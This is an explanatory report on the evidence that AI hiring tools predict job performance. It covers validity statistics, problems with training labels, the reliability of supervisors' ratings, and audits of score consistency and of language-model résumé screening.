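# Do AI hiring tools predict job performance? The validity evidence and the missing outcomes of rejected candidates

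## What would it mean for a hiring tool to predict job performance?

An AI hiring tool is software that turns something an applicant has supplied, such as a résumé, a recorded interview or the moves made in a short computer game, into a score, which may be a number or a rank. Employers buy most of these tools from specialist vendors and use the scores to decide whom to interview and whom to reject. Vendors often say the score predicts job performance, meaning that people who score high will do the job better than people who score low. Psychologists have tested the same kind of claim about interviews and aptitude tests for about a century, and most of their vocabulary applies unchanged to AI tools.

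### The tools and where they sit

Employers mostly use the tools near the start of hiring, before a candidate has spoken to anyone, according to *Recruitment rewired* (2026). For that report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked with more than 30 employers who had volunteered.

Employers often filter applications first with fixed rules, such as yes-or-no questions about the right to work in the country, and this step involves no prediction. A résumé screener then scores the applicant's skills and experience from the résumé or application form. Some screeners look for keywords, and others compare the text with the job description or with the résumés of people the employer hired before. Some newer ones use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to rank a batch of résumés against the job description.

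Candidates who get through may then take a test. Some tests are ordinary questionnaires, while game-based ones record how a person plays, such as how fast they react or how much risk they accept, and turn this into scores for traits or abilities. Interviews come next. In a recorded interview, the candidate answers preset questions on camera without an interviewer, and software transcribes and scores the answers. In an AI-led interview, a conversational system asks the questions. Personality inference, in which software estimates traits from the wording, tone and content of what a candidate says or writes, can happen at several of these stages. The ICO's *Key findings* describes employers who did this with video interviews, but none who used biometric data to detect emotions. Human interviews and the offer usually follow.

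In one of the regulator's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of personality traits that the company considers desirable for the role.

Employers tend to describe the scores as advice to a recruiter. The ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement, particularly when rejecting candidates. By contrast, only 6% of US hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius, a company that sells help with résumés, said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, as CPA Practice Advisor reported in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The ICO's sample is small and British, but its staff examined documents and procedures as well as asking questions, so its findings are the better guide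 to what happens to candidates with low scores.

### How widely employers use them

The most careful measurement of use is *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American professional body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Among the HR professionals who answered, 27% worked in organisations that used AI in recruiting and 39% in organisations that used it anywhere in HR. AI was used in HR at 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so differences of a point or two mean little.

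The 27% includes uses that don't evaluate candidates, such as scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share of employers that score candidates with AI is probably lower. The share of applicants who encounter such a tool may well be higher, because the largest employers have adopted AI most extensively and also attract the most applications.

Companies that sell hiring products report higher adoption. Greenhouse, a hiring-software vendor, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, and 52% said they were already implementing AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). In the Resume Genius survey, nearly 80% of managers used AI somewhere in hiring. Both companies asked broader questions of people closer to recruitment, and both had an interest in the answer. The *Resourcing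 and talent planning report 2026* from the CIPD, the British counterpart of SHRM, described the adoption of many recruitment technologies in Britain as still "fairly limited". In 2026, AI in recruitment seems to be common among very large employers but still a minority practice among employers as a whole.

### Score, criterion and correlation

To say that a score predicts performance, one must first choose a measure of performance, called the criterion. Campion (2025) reviewed the research on AI in hiring in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* and reached a favourable conclusion. The studies in that review use supervisors' ratings as the criterion for managers and call-centre staff, and staying in the job for schoolteachers. A score that predicts who will stay may not predict who will do good work, so the claim that a tool "predicts success"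 is incomplete without the criterion.

The validity coefficient, written r, is the correlation between a score and a criterion measured for the same people. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the criterion can be predicted exactly from the score. At 0, the two have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that high scorers tend to do worse on the criterion.

In practice the correlations are modest. SIOP, the professional society of psychologists who study work, lists figures from a 2022 re-analysis of decades of studies by Paul Sackett and colleagues. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers to a common standard, rank highest at 0.42. Tests of cognitive ability are at 0.31, and measures of how well a person's interests fit the job are at 0.24. These figures are corrected, meaning the researchers raised the correlations they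 observed to offset known flaws in the data. Campion gives mental ability tests about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after, so two vendors could report the same result with one number twice the other.

Researchers collect the data in one of two ways. In a predictive study, they score applicants, the employer hires some of them, and months or years later the researchers compare the scores with the hires' job performance. Predictive validity is how well the scores forecast that performance. In a concurrent study, researchers give the tool to current employees and compare the scores with their present performance. Concurrent studies are quicker, but employees already know the job, have managed to keep it, and have less reason than applicants to polish their answers. A concurrent result is therefore indirect evidence of how well the tool works on applicants.

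Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same person. If a game often puts the same candidate in the top tenth on Monday and the bottom half on Tuesday, its scores are mostly noise and can predict little about job performance. The criterion can also be unreliable. If supervisors' ratings are erratic, even scores from an excellent test will correlate with them only weakly.

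### Claims that sound like prediction

Much of the evidence vendors offer doesn't measure job performance. The most common substitute is a match score, which measures how similar the text of a résumé is to the job description. The score may be useful for sorting candidates, but it doesn't reflect how anyone later performed, and candidates can raise it by rewording their résumés. A career expert at Resume Genius, quoted by CPA Practice Advisor, in effect advises them to do this, saying that a résumé should clearly match the posting and have keywords that are easy to spot.

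Agreement with human raters is a better substitute for job performance. Researchers have built models that score applications and agree with trained raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, with a correlation of roughly 0.60 in a study that Campion cites. That is good evidence that software can replace the raters, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right. Suppose recruiters' ratings correlate 0.20 with later performance, and a tool correlates 0.60 with those ratings but picks up nothing else related to performance. The tool's correlation with performance is then 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.12. The same caution applies to the Greenhouse poll, in which 40% of those who had added AI interviews said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. They judged those candidates strong during hiring, before the candidates had done any work.

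AI tools that infer personality have a similar weakness. Campion found several studies in which the AI scores correlated with candidates' self-reports on personality questionnaires, but none that had yet shown the scores to predict job performance.

Fairness audits typically check for adverse impact, a markedly lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. One American standard is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Choosing applicants at random would meet this standard on average without predicting anyone's job performance. Reducing group differences can also make a tool less predictive. Campion describes attempts to do this by adjusting algorithms, which slightly reduced validity.

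Content validity is a legitimate alternative to a correlation. A test has content validity if it samples the work itself or the knowledge the work requires, as when a call centre applicant handles a simulated call. An employer can argue for content validity by comparing the test with the job, without any performance data, but this comparison doesn't estimate how much better high scorers will do.

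### What a correlation of 0.24 is worth

In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that convert a validity coefficient, r, into the share of hires who will turn out well. The calculation also uses the base rate, which is the share of people who would do well without any selection by the test, and the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer hires.

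Take 1,000 applicants, half of whom would do well in the job. The employer hires the 100 with the highest scores, and r between score and performance among all applicants is 0.24, which lies between the uncorrected and corrected figures that Campion gives as typical. Assume too that scores and performance both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The formula, set out in the technical note *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, divides the probability that an applicant both scores above the cut-off and performs well by the probability of scoring above the cut-off:

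P(does well | hired) = P(score above cut-off and does well) / P(score above cut-off)

With these inputs, the numerator is about 0.067 and the denominator is 0.10, so the answer is about 0.67. Hiring by lottery would give 0.50.

| | Would do well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Rejected | 433 | 467 | 900 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The employer gains seventeen more good hires in every hundred, a third of the difference between a lottery and a perfect test, and the average hire performs about 0.42 standard deviations above the average applicant. The gain grows as the employer becomes more selective. If it took the top 1%, as the graduate scheme with 10,000 applications would if it went by score alone, about 74 in 100 would do well, compared with 58 if it took the top half. The base rate matters just as much. In a job that 90% of applicants could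 do well, the top tenth by score would yield about 96 good hires in 100 instead of 90.

The comparison so far is with a lottery, but few employers hire that way. At the r of 0.42 that SIOP lists for structured interviews, about 79 of the 100 would do well. An employer who replaced good structured interviews with a tool with an r of 0.24 would end up with worse staff, though perhaps more cheaply.

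The score is weak evidence about any one applicant. A third of those hired do not do well. Of the 100 applicants with the lowest scores, 33 would have done well, so rejecting them is a mistake known as a false rejection. If two applicants are picked at random, the one with the higher score is the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Differences in score account for about 6% of the variation in performance (0.24 squared). Even a flawless test would reject 400 of the 500 good applicants, because there are only 100 places. The tool rejects 433, and its errors account for the additional 33.

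The same correlation (r) between scores and job performance can therefore mean both that a tool improves an employer's hiring and that its score was close to a coin toss for an individual rejected applicant.

### Two gaps in the ground truth

A real employer would see only the first row of that table. Ground truth is the actual outcome being predicted, which here is how well each applicant performs or would have performed. Employers' data on it is incomplete in two ways.

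An employer has no job performance data for the candidates it rejects. The graduate scheme fills 100 places, and the employer never learns how the other 9,900 applicants would have worked out. Greenhouse says that only three in 100 applications reach an interview. In the same poll, 90% of employers believed that they had turned away real candidates because they suspected a fake or AI-generated application, but they cannot confirm this. Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone records. The missing outcomes also affect the base rate. The printed tables in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* define it as the share of present employees considered satisfactory, which an employer can count, but the employer can only guess the share of all applicants who would do well.

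Employers can observe how hired candidates perform, but they measure it unreliably. A common rule of thumb puts the reliability of job performance measures at 0.52, where 1 would mean that repeated measurements always gave the same result, and SIOP warns against using that number without local evidence. In the SHRM survey, 56% of HR professionals said their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

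## What do the tools treat as a good employee?

Employers seldom know how well a candidate would have performed, but anyone who builds a hiring tool by machine learning has to give the software some outcome to predict. This outcome is the label. The developer collects records of past candidates or employees, each pairing data about a person, such as the words of a résumé, with a label such as "hired" or "not hired". The software then adjusts the weight it gives to each item of data until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. When a new candidate applies, the score is in effect an estimate of

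P(label is positive | the candidate's data)

If the label records who got an interview, a high score means that the candidate resembles people who got interviews. More records make that estimate more precise, but it is still about interviews. Developers usually test the tool against the same kind of label, so the test doesn't reveal flaws in the label.

### Interview ratings

A common label for an interview tool is the mark that trained people gave to earlier candidates' answers. Campion, who is otherwise favourable to such tools, says that if an organisation trains a tool on its own past interview ratings, those ratings must have been valid.

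An interview rating reflects nothing that happens after the interview. A model trained on ratings from many interviewers largely averages out individual errors, such as those from one interviewer's bad day, but it keeps the errors they share. If interviewers gave too much credit to people who speak fluently, the model will too, for every candidate. The better studies of automated interviews therefore also compare the scores with later job performance.

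### Past decisions to interview or hire

Records of who reached an interview, received an offer or joined the company are even easier to obtain, because recruitment software already stores them. They don't show how well new employees did the job. A tool trained on them treats every rejected candidate as a bad one, so a mistaken rejection becomes an example of whom to reject in future. Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers in this way.

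The best-known case is Amazon's, described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for particular job functions and locations to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

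By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but the models could still sort candidates unfairly in other ways.

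Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Retellings concentrate on the bias, but Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Dastin did not report which outcome the engineers had attached to each résumé, so the models may have learned from who got hired or simply from who had applied. Nothing in the account suggests that the team had data on how anyone performed in the job.

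Software trained on biased hiring decisions does not always reproduce the bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) presents a formal model in which recruiters' inconsistency helps the software learn. If recruiters usually reject one kind of candidate but occasionally let one through, the software can learn from how those few did at the next stage that the recruiters were wrong. If recruiters are consistent in their bias, the data contain too few exceptions, and the software codifies the bias or makes it worse. The software can correct the bias only if its training data include outcomes from a later stage than the résumé screen.

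Biased labels can also make a fairness test misleading. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes how Sariola and colleagues analyzed data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Models that looked unbiased on the usual measures had a 10% disparity once the researchers corrected the labels in the test data.

### What Eightfold's accuracy figures measure

Seemingly strong evidence for a current product also uses past decisions as the label. Eightfold, a recruitment software vendor, sells a model that rates the match between a candidate and a job from zero to five stars. Employers use it mainly in the first phase of external applications, according to Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026).

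*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Eightfold's model with nine language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. All four researchers worked at Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Their main measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen candidate with a positive label higher than a randomly chosen candidate with a negative label. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Eightfold's model reached 0.85, and the best language models reached 0.77.

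The study counted candidates as successful if they got, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or the job, so someone who did badly in the interview would still count as a success. It has no data on job performance. An AUC of 0.85 means that in 85 of 100 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Eightfold's model gave the successful candidate the higher score. A tool with an AUC of 1 would rank every candidate the employers had advanced above every candidate they hadn't, even where the employers had chosen badly.

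The comparison also favoured Eightfold's model. Eightfold had trained it on hiring data from before the test period, so it had learned what employers tend to choose. The language models got only the résumé, the job description and a prompt asking them to judge factors such as relevant experience, skills, seniority and education.

Recruiters may also have seen Eightfold's scores before they made the decisions that became the labels. Eightfold (2025) says its platform can show employers the match score and rank candidates by it. If recruiters saw the scores of the candidates in the study, and a high score made them more likely to invite someone, the score helped to create the outcome it was then credited with predicting. The language models' scores had no such influence. Anzenberg and colleagues do not list this as a limitation, and nobody outside the company can tell how large any effect was.

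Eightfold's advantage, even in agreement with recruiters, depends on the statistic. The researchers also split candidates at each model's median score and calculated F1, which combines the share of selected candidates who had positive labels with the share of positively labeled candidates who were selected. Eightfold's model scored 0.753 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.749.

Predicting recruiters' decisions still has some value. If an employer's interviews are good at identifying strong employees, a tool that predicts who will reach and pass them saves the time the employer would have spent on other applicants.

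### Resemblance to current high performers

The vendor pymetrics, whose games now belong to the assessment company Harver, chose a label closer to the job. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Four of its eight authors worked at pymetrics, which also paid Northeastern University for the audit the paper reports.

A pymetrics analyst first finds out how the client measures performance in the role. Employees in that role play 12 short games drawn from psychological studies, and the client provides their performance data. The measures differ between clients, and Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explained in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics staff reduce them to a single form that can serve as the label. The client's high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, become the "in group". The "out group" is a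 sample from pymetrics' database of more than two million players, chosen to approximate the likely applicants. The software then learns to distinguish the two groups by how they played, using 64 features in the version the auditors examined. Applicants whose play resembles that of the in group get high scores.

The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees go in the in group, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) noted in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The out group matters just as much, because it represents people in general rather than the firm's weaker employees. The model therefore learns how the firm's good employees differ from people in general, and the weaker employees will share some of those differences.

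Suppose that 60% of the firm's staff play cautiously, compared with 30% of players in the database, because past recruiters liked cautious people. If strong and weak performers are equally likely to play cautiously, caution doesn't predict who does the job well, but the model will still raise the scores of cautious applicants. The in group also can't include any kind of person the firm has never hired.

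The small sample is another weakness. With 50 employees and 64 features, quirks of those employees can look like a pattern, although Wilson and colleagues considered the algorithm a reasonable choice for so little data. They reported that pymetrics also studies the job performance of candidates its clients hire. Their audit covered fairness but not whether the games measure anything related to job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. After the sale, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) described the same comparison between an employer's top performers and a baseline sample.

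*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) examined what 18 assessment vendors had published about their products and found that eight built assessments from data on the client's past and current employees.

### Length of stay

How long someone stays in a job is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Campion cites studies that predicted turnover among schoolteachers from their work history, and turnover and job performance together among warehouse workers. Campion illustrates such a model as a series of questions about whether the candidate has relevant experience, whether it was with only one employer, and whether the candidate stayed there for a long time. Each yes lowers the predicted risk of leaving.

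When a tool uses length of stay to define a good employee, a mediocre employee who stays for ten years counts as a success, and an excellent one who leaves after a year for a better job counts as a failure. People also leave because of low pay or a bad manager, but the model's only inputs are data about the candidate, so it links departures the employer caused to the traits of the people who left.

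A tool trained to predict how long people stay may also learn to favour people who are less able to leave. One company found that the distance between home and workplace strongly predicted length of stay. A tool that used distance would favour some neighbourhoods over others, and so could favour some racial groups. An employer with high training costs may still have good reason to care about how long people stay.

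### Supervisors' ratings

Supervisors' ratings come closest to what most employers mean by performance, and researchers use them more than any other measure. But each rating is one person's opinion, so researchers estimate how reliable the ratings are by correlating two people's ratings of the same employees.

The long-standing rule of thumb of 0.52 for the interrater reliability of supervisors' performance ratings is probably too low. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argued that earlier estimates had mixed raters who knew the employee unequally well, such as a direct supervisor and a more senior leader. In the 22 samples where both raters supervised the employee directly, the average reliability was 0.65. It was 0.67 for ratings collected for research and 0.60 for ratings made in the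 ordinary running of the organisation, which a hiring tool is more likely to learn from.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also found an average reliability of 0.65, across 132 samples, using a method that prevents very large studies from dominating the average. Reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and the researchers advised against using a single overall figure. The two analyses make a strong case against 0.52 as a default. But even at 0.65, two supervisors would disagree about which of two employees is better more than a quarter of the time, if ratings are normally distributed.

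Psychologists also disagree about what differences between supervisors' ratings mean. A difference is error if both supervisors see the same work and one rates it carelessly, but both ratings may be right if one supervisor sees how an employee treats customers and the other sees the paperwork.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which something other than performance affects the rating. The hiring score itself is an obvious possible source. A supervisor who knows that a new employee scored in the top tenth may expect more, give better assignments and interpret mistakes more kindly. Even a small effect of this kind can produce a respectable correlation. If a score has no relation to performance, but knowledge of it accounts for 4% of the variation in supervisors' ratings, the correlation between score and rating will be √0.04, or 0.20. Campion gives the same figure as typical of mental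 ability tests before correction. Employers can prevent this contamination by keeping the scores from supervisors until they have submitted their ratings.

### How unreliable ratings change the correlation

Suppose a rating is the sum of true performance and random error, and the error is unrelated to the hiring score. Reliability is then the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true performance. The error widens the spread of the ratings but adds nothing to their relationship with the score, so the correlation shrinks:

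r(observed) = r(true) × √reliability

If the true correlation is 0.30 and the reliability is 0.52, researchers will observe about 0.22. They can also work backwards:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √reliability

The corrected figure depends on the reliability they assume. For an observed correlation of 0.20, the estimates above give the following results.

| Ratings | Reliability | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|
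| Long-standing rule of thumb | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Managers | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Ratings made in ordinary operations | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Average in both recent analyses | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Employees who are not managers | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Correcting for unreliable ratings is reasonable because employers benefit from the work itself, and the corrected figure estimates how well the score predicts the work rather than one supervisor's view of it. But the adjustment is larger when the ratings are less reliable, so a vendor that assumes a reliability of 0.52 will report a higher validity coefficient than one that assumes 0.65 from the same data. Unreliable ratings also can't explain the whole difference between Campion's typical figures of 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. Even a reliability of 0.52 raises 0.20 only to 0.28. The rest presumably comes from an adjustment for range restriction, the narrower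 spread of scores among people who got the job.

The formula fails if the error is related to the score. In the contamination example, it would turn a meaningless correlation of 0.20 into 0.28. A similar problem would arise if supervisors shared a prejudice with the people whose decisions trained the tool, because the score and the rating would favour the same candidates.

### Is there one answer to how someone would have performed?

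The formula also assumes that each person has a single true level of performance behind the ratings, but employees and their supervisors often disagree about what it is. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* combined 115 samples covering 37,752 people and found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after correction. Some people overrate themselves more than others, which would explain part of the disagreement, but employees and supervisors may also have different ideas of what good work is.

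Performance also depends on what happens after hiring. The same person may do well with proper training and a patient manager, and badly on an understaffed team. The question of how well a candidate would have performed therefore has no single answer until someone specifies the job, the period, the measure and the conditions. One workable definition is the candidate's average performance across the managers and teams they might have joined. That average exists in principle, but no employer can observe it, even for the people it hires, because each of them goes through the first year only once.

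Managers, teams and training assigned after hiring limit how well any score can predict performance. If they account for 30% of the variation in true performance, even a flawless score could correlate with it at no more than √0.70, or about 0.84. Researchers comparing that score with performance ratings that have a reliability of 0.65 would see a correlation of about 0.67.

The products take some of this into account. pymetrics trained models for particular roles at particular clients, and Eightfold emphasises that its match score rates a candidate for a specific job, not in general. But the inputs Eightfold lists describe only the job and the candidate, so two people who apply for the same post with equivalent résumés should get the same score, even if one would work for a much better manager.

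## What can be tested without any outcome data, and how do the tools do?

A hiring tool should give equivalent résumés the same score, and it should certainly give the same score to a résumé submitted twice. Anyone who can use the tool can check this without any data on job performance. An applicant's ability to do the job doesn't depend on whether the résumé is a PDF or plain text, or on which day the software reads it. Score differences caused by these things are errors, and they limit how well the score can predict performance.

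### The reliability ceiling

Random error in the score weakens its correlation with performance, just as error in supervisors' ratings does. In the best possible case the score would match performance perfectly apart from that error. This gives an upper limit:

r(score, performance) ≤ √(reliability of the score)

A tool whose scores have a reliability of 0.25 can't have an r above √0.25, or 0.5. Measures of job performance are also unreliable, which lowers the limit further. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual for personnel researchers, gives the limit as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.65, the same tool's observed r can be at most √(0.25 × 0.65), or about 0.40.

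This ceiling is high compared with what hiring tests achieve. An r of 0.24 requires a reliability of only 0.24², or about 0.06, so a very erratic tool could in principle predict that well. Inconsistent scores therefore rarely disprove a modest claim about validity, but they matter much more to the individual candidate. Suppose an employer takes the top tenth of applicants by score, and the tool then scores everyone again. If the scores are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

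| Reliability of the score | Highest possible r with performance | Share of the first top tenth who make the second top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 51% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 78% |

At a reliability of 0.75, which many researchers would call good, about half of the successful applicants would fail on a second run.

Employers can reduce random error cheaply by running the tool several times and averaging the scores. If a single run has a reliability of 0.25, the average of four independent runs has a reliability of 4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25), or 0.57, and the ceiling on its validity rises from 0.50 to 0.76. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that recur on every run, such as a lower score for an unusual file format.

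### The same candidate, scored again

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, tested two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimated personality from a résumé or social media profile. They ran material from 94 people through both products, then changed things that should make no difference, such as the file format, the source of the text and the date of the run. They used 0.90 as the minimum reliability for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the preferred level.

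Both products were substantially unstable. Crystal, for example, often gave the same résumé different personality scores when it was submitted as a PDF and as raw text. This is the cleanest comparison because only the file format changed. A résumé and a social media profile contain different information, so some difference between their scores may be legitimate. The audit dates from 2021, and both products may have changed since.

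A more recent test covered two platforms that score CVs, Manatal and Talenteria. For *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), the London-based campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of both as an employer. It reused its own past job adverts to post ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members then applied with their real work histories, one for each role, and each sent one CV to all ten listings.

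Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer's CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist's. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist a 28% match in eight of ten applications. When the researchers sent ten copies of a CV to a single Talenteria listing, the scores still varied.

The researchers also set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal officers scored below 6, while others did not. The platform applied the rule inconsistently. It left those two uncategorised, and it rejected two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

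These results don't give a reliability figure, because the researchers used one person per role, and reliability depends on how much scores differ between candidates. But it can be roughly estimated. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so a range of 1.73 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.56 for the same CV. If the scores of all applicants had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, error would make up about 14% of the variation, and the reliability would be a respectable 0.86. If the applicants were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.8, error would make up about half of the variation. Inconsistent scoring therefore does the most harm when employers are choosing among similar candidates, which is also when they most need the scores.

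Talenteria also offers video interviews with an AI interviewer. Staff gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The sessions differed slightly because the interviewer made up its own follow-up questions, which staff answered with a stock reply, and sometimes repeated a question or fell silent. But this variation came from the tool, and a real candidate would have faced it too.

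Talenteria (2026) accepted that its evaluations may vary somewhat, but said that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It said that since the test it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to the GPT-5 family, and that it now extracts specific criteria from each job description instead of using broad ones such as "skills". The results may therefore not describe the current product, but the company gave no figures showing that its scores had become more consistent. Manatal did not reply.

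### How consistent are general-purpose models?

Some recruiters paste résumés into a chatbot instead of using a specialist product. *Fairness Is Not Enough* estimates the reliability of this practice. In 2025, Kevin Webster, an independent researcher, asked 13 versions of eight companies' free chatbots to rate fictitious résumés from 1 to 100, submitting each résumé three times in separate chats.

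Three chatbot versions had a reliability of at least 0.90, and most of the others were between 0.75 and 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4 was between 0.50 and 0.75, and Grok 3 and Mistral's reasoning model were below 0.50. Even the high figures probably overstate the chatbots' reliability, because Webster designed the résumés to be strong, middling and weak matches for their target jobs, and candidates who are far apart are easier to rate consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the three most reliable, yet its ratings of the weak résumé had a standard deviation of almost 30% of their average.

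Results can also vary with the choice of model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models judged the same résumés and disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of them. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month and lets some customers choose the model, so two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart could get scores from different models.

### Tests with a known right answer

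A tool could pass every test of consistency by giving all candidates a score of 70. Webster also tested for this, using résumés that didn't fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

To measure this more finely, researchers need pairs of candidates in which one is known to be better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, starting from 186 real job postings in 25 categories. They used a language model to split each posting into required and preferred qualifications, then generated a basic résumé for each job that met exactly the required ones. They made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. The better candidate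 in each pair therefore had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

The researchers gave the pairs to nine language models, which could choose either candidate or abstain. They call the share of correct choices "criterion validity". The name is misleading to anyone who uses "criterion" as psychologists do, for an outcome such as job success, because the test doesn't measure one. Choosing at random without abstaining would give 50%. In the table, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher one is for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

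| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
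| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The larger and newer models were nearly perfect when candidates were three qualifications apart, but even the best missed roughly one pair in ten when candidates were one qualification apart. Castleman and colleagues suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs, so the first column may be the most relevant.

For the median model, 93% of errors were abstentions, meaning the model chose neither candidate, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. Llama 3.3 70B has the worst score in the first column, but 94% of its errors were abstentions, so it seldom chose the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, as it chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

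An abstention does little harm if a recruiter then looks at both résumés, but many real systems have to produce a ranking and so must break the tie. For pairs one qualification apart, GPT-5 picks the better candidate in about 86 of 100 when abstentions count as errors. If a coin toss settled each abstention, that would rise to about 93, assuming abstentions make up the same share of its errors on these pairs as on all pairs.

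The researchers also tested pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording and different signs of race or gender, where the right answer was to abstain. On software engineering résumés, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Models that chose a candidate sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. When the résumés indicated race or gender openly, for example through an award from a professional association, models wrongly preferred the White man in 14% of cases, against an average of 24% for the other groups.

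Generated résumés are tidier than real ones. When the researchers repeated the software engineering test with anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97% to 92%, GPT-5 from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed about the same. The order of the models changed little, so the test with generated résumés seems more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they will be right in practice.

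The models were also more accurate on pairs of candidates who differed in educational credentials (85% correct) than on pairs who differed in soft skills such as curiosity (81%).

### Newer models and the form of the question

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025. In *Can AI Judge You?*, published in November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb applied the same method to four open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download): DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They built 210 résumés for 14 Indian job descriptions, in fields from software to orthopaedic surgery, and had each model evaluate every résumé 20 times.

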